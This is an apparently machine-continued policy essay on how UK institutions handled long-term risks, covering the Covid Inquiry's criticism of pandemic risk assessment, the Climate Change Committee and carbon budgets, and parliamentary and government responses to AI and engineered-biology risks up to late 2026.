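Between 2008 and 2019, the assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The government could not produce this plan when the Inquiry asked for it. The closest documents were a 2003 interim plan for a single health agency and a 2014 MERS plan that Public Health England had written for its own use. Hallett is "not therefore satisfied that such plans ever existed".

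This is perhaps the most damaging finding about the register, because avoiding the failure required no foresight. Anyone with the authority to ask for the plan could have discovered the problem. Officials copied the reassurance from one edition to the next, and neither ministers nor outside reviewers checked it.

Hallett identifies five flaws in the assessment of risk. Officials relied on a single pandemic scenario, neglected prevention, overlooked how one emergency can cause another, paid too little attention to vulnerable people, and failed to connect the assessment to what the country could do. These flaws reinforced one another. Because nobody had planned to stop a pandemic, nobody had studied the side effects of trying. A government board noted in April 2022 that lockdown partly accounted for a 25 percent fall in GDP between February and April 2020, yet the assessments still contained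 no full analysis of such measures.

Several people had seen these problems earlier. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 flu pandemic, reported unease that people would mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. In a 2013 letter to Cameron, Walport complained that departments made much better use of the assessment in handling emergencies than in preventing them. He repeated the point to officials twice in 2014, and later said he had begun to sound "like a broken record". In July 2019 his successor, Patrick Vallance, wrote to Hammond that the assessment did not adequately show how risks were connected. Hammond agreed that this was worth exploring.

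Walport and Vallance were appointed scientists, which presumably made it easier for them to criticise the assessment. But most of the people they had to persuade were civil servants, who did not face elections either. Protection from voters may have helped produce the warnings, but it did not lead anyone to act on them.

### What the Lords, Wales and Finland said before 2020

A House of Lords committee reported on England's defences against infection in 2003, the year of SARS, and on pandemic flu in 2005, when bird flu was spreading in Asia, and again in 2009, during the swine flu pandemic. Another committee looked more widely in 2008 and discussed the danger of diseases that pass from animals to people. The House seems to have held no comparable inquiry in the following decade, when officials were settling on 200 deaths as the worst case for a new disease. The peers were useful critics,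 but their attention followed the news, much as one would expect of elected politicians.

Before 2020, Sophie Howe, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, concentrated on subjects such as transport, housing, skills and childhood trauma. Pandemic planning was not among her priorities. Her office might have been expected to notice that the Welsh Government, despite its legal duty to think about prevention and the long term, had never assessed how a pandemic would affect Wales.

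Welsh ministers relied on the UK assessment instead. Mark Drakeford, the First Minister, told the Inquiry that it was sensible to use the UK government's expertise. This saved effort, but the UK assessment did not account for the particular health and circumstances of the Welsh population. The Welsh Government did keep a register of risks to its own work. In 2014 the register listed pandemic flu as one of five examples of national hazards. By 2019 it had dropped pandemic flu and covered every kind of emergency with the phrase "disruption event". The register's scores suggested that the government had become better able to cope with a pandemic.

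Andrew Goodall, the head of the Welsh civil service since 2021, admitted that the entries were too general and had probably given false reassurance. A 2023 review recommended a separate Welsh risk register, but Hallett found that it was still not in place in June 2024. A Welsh group set up to learn from a 2016 flu exercise had left 7 of its 22 tasks unfinished when Covid-19 arrived.

Wales did better in some ways. Hallett thought its voluntary organisations were more involved in planning than those elsewhere in the UK, and two of her expert witnesses said that Scotland and Wales had worked on pandemic preparedness between 2012 and 2016 when the UK government had not. Neither point is clear evidence that the Future Generations Act helped, since Scotland had no such law and public bodies in Wales did not have to follow the Act until April 2016.

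Finland's Committee for the Future does not appear to have warned about Covid-19 either. In 2019, people close to the committee described its successes to Koskimaa and Raunio, but these were on other subjects. The French Senate's foresight delegation had a better record on pandemics because of Fabienne Keller's 2012 report, but the state still let its stockpile of masks shrink.

Finland kept its stockpile because a different body, the National Emergency Supply Agency, was responsible for it. The agency, founded in 1993, stores fuel, grain and medical supplies for war or other crises. A levy on energy pays for much of its work through a fund outside the ordinary state budget. In March 2020 the government began sending protective equipment from these stores to hospitals, while many other countries were competing to buy it.

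This arrangement combines an insulating device with a constraining one. Appointed staff manage the stores, and the levy provides money that ministers would otherwise have to find each year by cutting something else. Finland's war with the Soviet Union and long border with Russia probably mattered too, since they have given voters good reasons to support emergency supplies. The policy has had wide political support for decades, so the agency should not get sole credit for it.

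The agency also made serious mistakes. Some of its masks were past their expiry dates, and in April 2020 it bought masks from China that turned out to be unsuitable for hospitals. Its chief executive, Tomi Lounema, resigned within days. Secure funding had maintained the stockpiles through many quiet years, but it had not prepared the agency to buy equipment quickly in a chaotic market.

### A ranking by independent experts

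The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, ranked 195 countries by their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and Johns Hopkins University produced it with help from researchers at the Economist Intelligence Unit. They did not answer to voters or work for the governments they were judging.

The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and the UK second for pandemic preparedness. The UK also came first for responding quickly to an epidemic and limiting its spread. New Zealand, which kept Covid-19 deaths very low by closing its borders and eliminating early outbreaks, came 35th. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the index had been "a very poor indicator of outcomes".

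Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the index, found in 2023 that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, after adjusting for differences in age and for deaths that official figures missed. The United States remained a striking exception. Although the UK came second overall, a careful reader could have found warnings in its lower rankings of 11th for its health system and 26th for its wider vulnerability to biological threats.

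British officials and ministers mostly noticed the good news. Hallett thinks such rankings may help explain why Hancock heard that the UK was among the best-prepared countries in the world. The rankings had to be based largely on published plans and laws, which are easier to compare than a country's ability to test thousands of people a day. Outsiders who judge a country by its government's plans can repeat the mistakes in them, and here their approval may have made officials more confident.

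### Electoral pressure or groupthink?

Many witnesses blamed the failure on groupthink, the tendency of group members to think alike and avoid challenging one another. They included Cameron, his chancellor George Osborne and the former health secretary Jeremy Hunt, as well as Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer during the pandemic, and his predecessor, Sally Davies. Jenny Harries, who led the UK Health Security Agency at the time, and Claas Kirchhelle, an expert witness on public health structures, rejected this explanation.

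This explanation suits politicians because it spreads the blame to their advisers. Hallett partly accepts it, but points out that "groupthink" describes an outcome without explaining how it came about. She finds that officials, experts and ministers shared three mistaken beliefs: that the UK was well prepared, that preparing for flu was enough, and that there was little need to study in advance how to suppress a pandemic.

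Electoral pressure is a poor explanation for the forecast. Voters never saw the classified assessment, and no minister would have lost votes if officials had raised the worst case for a new disease from 200 deaths to 200,000. Pandemic flu already topped the list. Officials seem to have chosen the low figure because they had SARS in mind. John and MacAskill describe this kind of mistake, which both elected and unelected people can make.

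Groupthink about the type of virus cannot explain the lack of preparation, because officials had correctly warned ministers about flu and the country was not ready for that either. The health department had not updated its pandemic flu strategy since 2011. Exercise Cygnus, a rehearsal for a flu pandemic in October 2016, had produced 22 lessons for the UK, and 14 were still incomplete in June 2020. Hospitals were working close to capacity every winter.

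Theories of electoral short-termism better fit the low spending on spare hospital beds and trained contact tracers, which cost money every year and which voters are unlikely to notice until an emergency. Hallett says politicians may be tempted to concentrate on immediate problems, and that they alone make decisions about money. But she did not try to measure how much elections influenced those decisions, and governments might also have kept spending low because advisers told them the country was well prepared.

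Much of the delay arose because, from 2018, the government moved staff from pandemic work to Operation Yellowhammer, its planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. Brexit was a political priority that came from a referendum, so elected politicians were responsible for that choice. However, an appointed manager facing the same deadline might well have done the same. The Cabinet Office had shifted resources to deal with at least 32 emergencies since 2009, and the pandemic programme was already running late. The Brexit planning also had some benefits, including about 15,000 extra staff and larger stocks of medicines.

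Northern Ireland is the closest example of preparation without elected ministers. Its power-sharing government collapsed in January 2017 and did not return until January 2020, leaving civil servants to run the departments. During that time, officials did not update the Northern Ireland risk assessment, which dated from 2013, and they paused work on preparing hospitals and social care. In November 2019 an internal email described the state of the emergency planning branch as "dire" and the branch as "not fit for purpose". If elections had been the main obstacle to preparation, officials might have made progress in this period.

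This is far from a clean test, because Northern Ireland's civil servants had no clear legal authority to make major decisions, and the email blamed a lack of investment over several years. An agency with its own budget and powers might have done much better. But the case suggests that removing elected politicians does little good if nobody else has the authority to act.

Politicians sometimes improved the plans by asking questions that experts had not. During Exercise Cygnus, officials asked Hunt to approve emptying the country's intensive care beds, arguing that this would save more lives overall. He refused, and officials wrote new procedures for such decisions. Oliver Letwin, who oversaw resilience as a cabinet minister until 2016, regretted not asking whether the experts had "asked the right questions", which he thought perhaps only an amateur could do.

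The scientific advisers were less independent than they might appear. One of their main groups on respiratory viruses answered questions from the health department and did not advise on hypothetical future diseases. Whitty said it would have been surprising for a committee to study something as drastic as lockdown between emergencies unless a senior politician had asked. Yet ministers relied on the advisers to tell them what mattered. Letting advisers choose some of their own subjects, as John and MacAskill propose for their research institutes, would address this problem without taking any decisions away from politicians.

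### The proposed statutory body

Hallett recommended a new independent body for emergencies that affect the whole country. It would be a watchdog, like the office the Lords committee proposed in 2021. It would advise governments, assess how well prepared they were and recommend what they needed, but ministers would still make the decisions. Parliament would establish it by law, and the UK government would sponsor it jointly with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Hallett wanted an interim version to start work within a year, by July 2025.

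The strongest argument for a permanent inspector is that nobody was checking the government's work. The Secretariat did not inspect departments, and its standards for local emergency planners were voluntary. It also stopped surveying those planners' capabilities after 2017 without a clear replacement. An inspector with the right to see documents could have asked for the SARS plan years before the Inquiry did. Publishing the answer would have given voters and opposition parties a way to judge ministers before a disaster, which is what Maskin and Tirole expect independent evaluators to do.

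The body would have been less certain to correct the forecast, because its experts would probably have come from the same profession as the existing advisers. The Global Health Security Index shows that independent experts can share the general view. Hallett recommends regular use of "red teams", groups of outsiders who look for weaknesses in a plan. She wants them to include people who are good at critical thinking but know little about the subject. Red teams might have helped, although governments can also ignore them.

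The UK Government replied on 16 January 2025. It accepted that independent strategic advice was "an essential component" of the system, but did not agree to create the body and said it would take more time to find the right solution. It pointed to improvements in scientific advice and to eight new groups of outside experts, each with an independent chair, who would challenge the NSRA. It also stressed that it would remain responsible for policy and spending.

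That last point is a weak objection, because Hallett had proposed leaving those decisions to ministers. The expert groups are more relevant because they can choose their own agendas, which should make it harder for a department to ignore an awkward possibility. But their job is to challenge the assessment of risks, and Hallett had already criticised an earlier version of the programme for leaving out strategy and planning. A group could improve the pandemic scenario without checking practical preparations, such as whether the masks fit.

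Hallett replied in a letter of 19 March 2025 (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025). She welcomed several changes, including the public register and a new committee of ministers, but said they had not fundamentally altered the system, and complained of "opaque language that conceals a lack of concrete action". She repeated that preparations had failed "in large part" because no permanent body existed to provide independent advice and assessment. This overstates the case. Such a body might have exposed the missing plans, but it would have had no power to make governments act, and they had already left many known problems unsolved.

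By its update of 8 July 2025, the Cabinet Office had marked two of Hallett's ten recommendations as closed, the committee of ministers and a regular report to Parliament. It had closed the second although the government had offered to continue its annual statement and had not promised the cost-benefit analysis that Hallett wanted. The recommendation for an independent body remained open, and her deadline for an interim version passed ten days later without one.

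The government had meanwhile set up its programme of expert advisers. Groups on subjects such as human behaviour, security and essential services commented on the assessment in early 2025, and experts on economics and vulnerable people were due to join the next round. The Cabinet Office planned to start another review of the NSRA's methods in late 2025.

In autumn 2025 the government held Exercise Pegasus, a national rehearsal for a pandemic. Hallett had recommended one at least every three years, followed by a published report within three months and an action plan within six. Those deadlines would make it easier for outsiders to notice if officials didn't finish acting on the lessons, as happened after Cygnus.

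## Independent climate advisers and statutory carbon targets

The UK has had a statutory climate watchdog since 2008, much like the one Hallett wanted for national emergencies. The Climate Change Committee advises ministers, checks their progress and reports to Parliament, but it cannot order anyone to cut emissions. Its advantage over the Welsh commissioner is that the law that created it also caps the country's emissions at a stated number of tonnes, so anyone can check whether the government is complying.

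The Climate Change Act began with unusually broad support. In October 2008, 465 MPs, including 131 Conservatives, voted for it, and only five Conservatives voted against, according to Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does and does not mean*. The Labour government had agreed to legislate only under heavy public and political pressure, including from the Conservative leader, David Cameron.

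### How carbon budgets work

The Act originally required the UK to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 80 percent from 1990 levels by 2050. In 2019 Parliament raised the target to net zero, meaning that by 2050 the country must remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits. Until then, carbon budgets cap the country's total emissions over each five-year period.

The committee recommends a level for each budget, ministers propose one, and Parliament votes on it about twelve years before the budget period starts. Ministers must publish policies for meeting the budget and, if they depart from the recommended level, their reasons. The committee reports on progress every year, and the government must reply.

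The long notice helps companies plan, but it also makes ambitious budgets easy to promise. The ministers who set a budget will nearly always have left office before it starts, leaving their successors to find policies to meet it.

Independent central banks inspired the committee, but it has much less power and weaker protection than they do. *The role of independent bodies in climate governance* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2018) describes a body with about 30 staff and an average budget of £3.7 million a year. Members' terms do not follow the electoral cycle, but ministers appoint the members and have sometimes rejected candidates. Ministers also control most of the money. The committee had 14 percent less to prepare its advice on the fifth carbon budget than on the fourth. In January 2026 a minister had to answer a question about why the government had appointed members for three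 years without open competition (UK Parliament, *Climate Change Committee*, 2026).

Courts provide the enforcement that the committee lacks. In 2022 the High Court ruled the government's net zero strategy unlawful, partly because the minister had approved it without knowing how much each policy would contribute. The policies that officials had quantified added up to about 95 percent of the cuts needed for the sixth budget. In 2024 the court ruled the government's replacement plan unlawful too, because the minister had assumed that every policy would succeed in full. Neither judgment ordered a particular cut in emissions, but the judges could test the plans against a numerical target, which a judge applying the Welsh Act usually cannot do.

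### The third budget, from advice to result

The third carbon budget, for 2018 to 2022, is the most recent to have ended. In December 2008 the committee recommended a budget that would cut emissions to 34 percent below 1990 levels by 2020, or to 42 percent below if countries reached a global deal. In 2009 Parliament adopted the 34 percent version, which allowed emissions equivalent to 2,544 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over the five years. Countries did not reach the expected deal. The committee later recommended the tighter budget anyway, but Parliament never adopted it.

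The official emissions total for 2018 to 2022 was 2,153 million tonnes, 15 percent below the cap. The cap was loose, so this is weak evidence that the Act worked. A 42 percent cut allows about 12 percent less emissions than a 34 percent cut (58 tonnes for every 66), so the UK would probably have met the tighter budget as well. The committee attributed the surplus mainly to causes other than climate policy, including the pandemic and the lasting effects of the 2008 financial crisis.

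The fourth budget was a better test of whether the Act can restrain a reluctant government. By 2011 the Treasury and others opposed the committee's recommendation. Parliament adopted the recommended level, but only with a promise to review it. The Act lets ministers loosen a budget only if circumstances have changed significantly, and they must ask for the committee's advice first. In 2014 the committee found no legal or economic basis for a change, and the government kept the budget.

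| Carbon budget | Cut from 1990 levels | What Parliament did with the advice | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to third, 2008–22 | 34% by 2020 | Adopted it in 2009 | Met |
| Fourth, 2023–27 | 50% by 2025 | Adopted the level in 2011, but did not tighten earlier budgets | On track |
| Fifth, 2028–32 | 57% by 2030 | Adopted the level in 2016, but left out international shipping | On track |
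| Sixth, 2033–37 | 78% by 2035 | Adopted it in 2021 | Not yet started |
| Seventh, 2038–42 | 87% by 2040 | Adopted it in June 2026 | Not yet started |

In 2018 Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan reported concern that the UK could miss its fourth and fifth carbon budgets. The committee now expects the country to meet both, according to Zemo's *Climate Change Committee urges faster electrification in latest progress report* (2026). But Parliament set those budgets before it adopted net zero, and the UK's 2030 pledge under the Paris climate agreement is stricter. Carbon Brief reports that 17 percent of the cuts needed to meet that pledge are not covered by any government plan.

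### What politicians do with the advice

The best-known study of the committee's influence is Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan's *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (2021). They collected every mention of the committee in Parliament from 2008 to 2018 and concluded that it serves mainly as a "knowledge broker", a source of information that politicians in all the major parties trust.

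In 2018, Averchenkova and colleagues reported that members of the two Houses had mentioned the committee 856 times between December 2008 and May 2018. From 2010 to 2017, members referred to it almost five times as often as to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In the debates on carbon budgets, fewer than 13 percent of the references to the committee were critical of it. Everyone who cited it when calling for action wanted the government to do more.

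Labour, in opposition for most of the period, accounted for about 60 percent of mentions of the committee in the Commons, and the Conservatives for just under 25 percent. When speakers in the carbon budget debates cited the committee and took a position on the government, they criticised the government about two-thirds of the time. The committee's role is close to the one Maskin and Tirole give to independent evaluators, except that its information mostly reaches voters through opposition politicians.

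A count of mentions can show that politicians found the committee useful in an argument, but not that the committee changed anyone's vote. A shadow minister who already wanted tougher policy had good reason to quote the body recommending it. Lord Deben, who chaired the committee while sitting in the Lords, made about 50 of the mentions, or 5.8 percent. Fankhauser had also been a member of the committee, as he and his co-authors disclose.

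The committee made the case for reforming the electricity market in 2009 and kept pressing until Parliament passed the reform in 2013. Its advice on spending had less success. *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) examined the government's replies to 592 recommendations from the committee's annual progress reports of 2009 to 2020. Ministers accepted 23 percent, hardly any of them in full. They were more likely to respond favourably to recommendations without numerical targets, which are also the easiest to accept without doing much.

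Written acceptance is an imperfect measure, as the Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies* acknowledges, because ministers may accept advice and never carry it out. They may also reject it and adopt something similar later. Even so, the committee has been much better at getting governments to promise cuts than at getting them to adopt its policies. Parliament has set every carbon budget at the headline level the committee recommended, but ministers have rejected or avoided most of its advice on how to meet those budgets.

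### Climate councils in other countries

More than 40 countries have set up climate advisory bodies, though few are independent of their governments. For years, Denmark did not follow the British model. According to ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses*, its politicians relied on agreements between parties to make climate policy last, and researchers thought its climate council had little influence. Even so, Denmark has cut its emissions roughly in half since 1990.

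Germany's 2019 climate law went further than the UK's by setting yearly emissions limits for each sector of the economy and requiring any ministry whose sector exceeded its limit to produce an emergency programme. In 2022 the country's council of experts found the transport ministry's programme too weak to assess in detail. The council had done its job, but the governing coalition found it easier to change the law than to cut emissions from cars. In 2024 it replaced the binding sector limits with a looser test for the whole economy.

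Comparative research on these bodies relies heavily on people close to them. For its case studies, the research organisation WRI (2022) interviewed the chair and another member of New Zealand's climate commission and, for the UK, Averchenkova and Fankhauser. Such people know how a council works from day to day but are also likely to think well of it.

In their International IDEA survey, Averchenkova and colleagues cover a wider range of institutions, using documents, databases of climate laws and interviews with seven experts. They recommend giving independent bodies for future generations clear mandates, legal protection and strong links with politicians, the media and civil society. They also conclude that no single reform can overcome short-termism. The advice is sensible, but they did not test whether countries with such bodies cut emissions faster than similar countries without them.

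### Why British emissions fell

Between 1990 and 2018 British emissions fell by more than 40 percent, while the economy grew by about 70 percent. The decline began well before the Act, largely because power companies switched from coal to gas in the 1990s, but it accelerated afterwards. The committee, the legal targets, cheaper technology and agreement between the parties could all have contributed, but their effects are hard to separate because each encouraged the others.

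Much of the recent fall in emissions came from electricity. Coal supplied around 40 percent of Britain's power in 2012, and the last coal plant closed in 2024. A tax on power stations' carbon emissions, introduced in 2013, contributed a lot to this decline. The economist Marion Leroutier compared the UK with a weighted combination of other European countries and estimated that the tax cut emissions from power by at least a fifth in an average year between 2013 and 2017. George Osborne, the elected chancellor who introduced the tax, could have done so without the committee or the Act.

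Offshore wind also became far cheaper. Developers needed guaranteed prices of about £150 a megawatt-hour in the first contracts of 2014, but the winners of a 2019 auction accepted about £40, both in 2012 prices. This was partly a global trend, but the contracts came from the electricity reform that the committee had promoted, so the effect of cheaper technology can't be fully separated from the effect of the committee's advice.

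The same targets and committee cover power stations, cars and home heating, but emissions from transport and buildings have fallen much more slowly than those from power. The legal framework can't explain that difference. There are few electricity companies, and a tax or contract can quickly change what they do, whereas millions of households have to replace their own cars and boilers. The Act may have helped governments cut emissions where a cheap option existed, but it has not been enough where the change is expensive or visible to voters. In 2023, for example, Rishi Sunak's government postponed its ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035 while the carbon budgets stayed in force.

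Agreement between the parties is the hardest cause to isolate, because it also produced the Act. The 2014 decision to keep the fourth carbon budget suggests that the law had some effect of its own when support weakened. However, the leaders of all the main parties still backed the Act at that time, and it has not yet had to restrain a government that rejects its aims.

### The same committee without a target

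The committee also advises on adaptation, meaning preparation for floods, heat and other effects of climate change. Every five years the government must assess the risks and then publish a programme for dealing with them. The committee reviews progress and ministers must respond, but the Act sets no numerical target for adaptation.

| | Cutting emissions | Adapting to climate change |
|---|---|---|
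| Target in law | Net zero by 2050, with five-year caps | None with a number |
| Specialist staff in 2018 | About 20 | 5 |
| Committee's progress reports | Every year | Every two years |
| Main court rulings | Against the government in 2022 and 2024 | For the government in 2024 |
| Recent assessment | On track for the fourth and fifth budgets | No outcome with good delivery in 2025 |

The committee is equally insulated from elections when it advises on emissions and on adaptation, so insulation cannot explain why the work on emissions has gone so much better. A plausible reason is that emissions have a statutory target and adaptation does not. When Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, challenged the government's adaptation programme in 2024, the High Court rejected its argument that the Act required specific and measurable objectives. The government's replies to the committee are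 similarly vague. Defra's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee 2025 adaptation progress report* covers all 59 recommendations, but on standards to protect the energy system from extreme weather, for example, the government promised only that the energy department would "consider" them.

Work on adaptation also started later and had fewer staff than work on cutting emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, but preparing for heat means different things for a hospital, a railway and a farm, so no single number could measure adaptation. Falling prices for wind and solar power have also made it easier to cut emissions, while flood walls have not become cheaper in the same way. Narrower targets, such as a maximum number of homes at high risk of flooding, would make neglect easier to see but would not pay for the defences.

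A disaster can push ministers to act on adaptation. The government had cut spending on flood defences in the years before the severe winter floods of 2013–14. After the floods, MPs used the committee's evidence of underinvestment to attack ministers, who eventually agreed to spend more. Repetition helps too. Dudley and colleagues found that ministers were nearly five times as likely to accept an adaptation recommendation if the committee had made it before. A watchdog that outlasts governments can keep repeating its advice until a flood makes people listen, though some of the damage has happened by then.

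The committee's warnings about heat are the clearest example of advice that went largely unheeded. By 2018 it had repeatedly told ministers that buildings would overheat. On 24 June 2026, when the minister Katie White asked MPs to approve the seventh carbon budget, she told them that it was the hottest June day ever recorded (Hansard's *Climate Change* (2026)).

### The campaign to repeal the Act

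MPs approved the seventh budget that day by 332 votes to 94 (Ayes and Noes, *How do MPs vote on Environment / Climate?*). Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens supported it, while the Conservatives and Nigel Farage's right-wing party, Reform UK, opposed it (Holder (2026), *'A decisive moment'*). The government had followed the committee's advice on the size of the cut, but announced the target without details of how the country would meet it (The UK News, *The UK government has set a target of an 87% cut*).

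The Conservatives announced in October 2025 that they would repeal the Act and abolish the committee. Theresa May, the former Conservative prime minister who introduced the net zero target, called the plan "a catastrophic mistake" (AGCC's *May brands Badenoch’s net zero move a catastrophic mistake*). Andrew Bowie, the Conservative MP who proposed a motion for repeal in September 2026, had earlier said on his website that he was proud of the UK's record and called the Act "landmark" (Hansard's *Energy* (2025)). Reform UK has gone further, and de Quay (2026), in *Beyond climate change denial?*, heard louder rejection of climate science at its 2026 conference, along with real concern about nature and food production.

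The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) argues that the Act's targets force ministers to choose policies that raise bills and drive industry abroad. British industry paid 26.63 pence per kilowatt-hour for electricity in 2024, more than twice as much as industry in Canada, Japan or South Korea. The Act counts only emissions inside the UK, so closing a chemical plant helps meet a carbon budget even if the country then imports the same chemicals. The party also points out that Britain produces only about 1 percent of global emissions, and says that other countries have not followed its example.

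Levies for renewable energy add to electricity bills, although the price of gas has been a larger cause of recent rises. The accounting rule rewards the loss of heavy industry, although emissions from everything the British consume, including imports, have fallen too. The committee expects the transition to save households money eventually, by about £1,400 according to Carbon Brief's *Reducing emissions 87% by 2040 would help ‘cut household costs by £1,400’* (2025). But that estimate depends on forecasts of technology and fuel prices, and much of the investment has to come before the savings.

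The party's complaint that the Act puts energy policy "in the hands of the unelected Climate Change Committee" bears more directly on insulation. It exaggerates the committee's power, since Parliament votes on every budget and ministers have ignored most of the committee's policy advice. The constraint on governments comes from the budgets, which earlier parliaments approved and courts can enforce. A government elected in 2029 will inherit emissions limits that run to 2042, which its voters may not want. Supporters of the Act would answer that binding later governments is its purpose, and that a new parliament can still change the law.

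The party also blames the Act for legal challenges to major projects, naming the HS2 railway, a third runway at Heathrow and the national roads programme. Campaigners ultimately lost all three cases, though the litigation took time and money. The rulings against the government's climate plans are better examples of judges using the Act to constrain ministers.

The prospect of repeal could weaken the Act's effect before any repeal happens. Kydland and Prescott's theory implies that a binding rule works only as long as people expect it to last. Two parties that could form the next government now promise to remove the targets. The next general election is due by August 2029, and a government with an ordinary majority in the Commons could then repeal the Act. The House of Lords could delay the bill, but by convention peers do not block a measure that the winning party promised in its manifesto.

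## Emerging technology: who warned and who acted

People who advise on advanced AI or engineered organisms lack the decades of measurements and the emissions target in tonnes that the Climate Change Committee can rely on. Peers, MPs, civil servants and commissioners have all published on emerging technology since 2016, so we can compare who first warned of the most serious dangers, how accurate their judgements have proved and what governments did in response.

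### The Lords on AI in 2018

The elected Commons reported on AI before the unelected Lords. In October 2016 the Commons Science and Technology Committee called for a standing commission on AI, though it thought specific regulation premature. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, appointed in June 2017, published *AI in the UK* (2018) after a nine-month inquiry. The report begins with an imagined day that includes two kinds of deception that have since become familiar: an MP insists that someone has copied her face into a damaging video, and a fraudulent email imitates a partner's writing style.

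The peers judged the longer term less well. They largely set aside artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, because they saw "little to no progress" towards it. They thought the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities. They reached these views despite receiving evidence from Simon Beard and colleagues, who study extreme risks, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Lords AI committee written evidence* records.

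Most computer scientists would probably have agreed with the peers at the time. But in the month the Lords appointed the committee, Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models. As of late 2026, the best models write software, prove new theorems and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

The committee's boldest recommendation was a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree on a framework for developing AI ethically. In its reply, the UK government described its new AI advisory bodies and a support package worth up to £950 million, but did not mention a summit. The UK hosted a global AI summit in November 2023, though probably more because of ChatGPT's release a year earlier than because of the committee's proposal.

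### Weapons and engineered biology

The 2018 committee also complained that the UK defined autonomous military systems differently from most other countries. The Ministry of Defence said it had "no plans" to change the definition. In 2023 a second Lords committee wanted an operational definition of autonomous weapons, human control at every stage of a weapon's life and international efforts to keep AI out of nuclear command, according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*.

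UK ministers again refused to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, explaining in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) that others might use one as the starting point for a ban. They agreed with the peers about human control, but said it was already their policy. On nuclear weapons, the most catastrophic danger in the Lords report, elected governments acted before the peers did. Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, although this was weaker than the prohibition the peers wanted.

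Engineered biology has a similar history. In 2021 the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee warned that the technologies needed to make a biological weapon were "rapidly progressing", and that Covid-19 might inspire imitators. The committee got the new biological security strategy it asked for, but the original, which Theresa May's government published in July 2018, already covered accidents and deliberate attacks. In 2024 ministers issued guidance asking synthetic DNA makers to screen orders and customers, but it offers limited protection because companies can ignore it.

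### A summit before an election

Rishi Sunak's government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Sunak also announced an AI Safety Institute to test such models, building on a taskforce the government had set up that year with £100 million. The next general election was due by January 2025, and Sunak called it for July 2024, eight months after the summit.

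Sunak acted on this danger close to an election, although a simple theory of electoral short-termism would predict that he would leave it to the next government. One reason, following Maskin and Tirole's model, may be that the Conservatives were so far behind in the polls that pandering was unlikely to keep them in office, while a historic summit offered a legacy. The institute also cost little, and no large group of voters had to give anything up for it.

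The institute survived the change of government, and Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. In Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a minister told peers that it helps the government identify new risks, including possible routes to superintelligence. In UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister wrote that the institute shares what it learns with similar bodies abroad and that the UK chairs their international network.

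Yet the institute is not insulated from politics, because it belongs to a government department and ministers could close it or redirect its work. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*, reported calls to give the institute a basis in law and to require licences for advanced AI. The institute is therefore a counterexample, though a limited one, to the idea that only people protected from elections will create lasting bodies to study extreme risks. Three years is not long, and neither party has yet had a strong reason to get rid of it.

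Elected governments have done much less to restrain AI companies, a step that might reduce jobs and investment. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the UK's protection, including no legal right for the state to examine models, no mandatory incident reporting and no "power to stop". This record is closer to what theories of electoral short-termism predict.

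### Peers who thought ministers worried too much

Three months after Bletchley, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) concluded that ministers had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". The committee called concerns about existential risk, a threat to human life worldwide, "exaggerated", and wanted more support for business and research and more attention to immediate harms such as cybercrime and discrimination. Its chair, Tina Stowell, warned against missing opportunities out of caution over "far-off and improbable risks", in a statement quoted in Burges Salmon's *Large language models and generative AI House of Lords report*.

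Peers with seats for life were telling ministers who faced an election to worry less about distant catastrophes, which is almost the reverse of what the case for insulation would suggest. The peers had also chosen to look only three years ahead, less than a full parliament. The inquiry opened with a promise to look at "the here and now", according to a transcript from UK Parliament.

The peers were, however, stricter than the government on testing. They wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, and thought it "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few companies, as Sunak's government was doing. They also noted that, unlike pandemics, AI catastrophes had no agreed warning signs. They asked the new institute to describe the engineering routes to such a catastrophe and the signs that would precede it.

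Later ministers did more with the commercial advice than with the advice on safety. In 2025 they set up a Sovereign AI Unit with £500 million to back British companies (Hansard, 2026). Industry was also asking for such help, so the decision cannot be credited to the peers alone. The Commons committee's list of gaps shows that evidence of safety before a model's release was still a problem in November 2026. By then the Lords committee had produced another report on AI, this one about copyright (SCL, *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report*).

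### How the forecasts look in late 2026

The peers thought an AI catastrophe was unlikely within three years. They used the National Risk Register's definition of a catastrophe, which is more than 1,000 deaths in the UK or tens of billions of pounds in damage. Nothing on that scale has happened, with two months of the period left. But even if the true chance had been 20 percent, a catastrophe would probably not have happened, so this barely tests their judgement.

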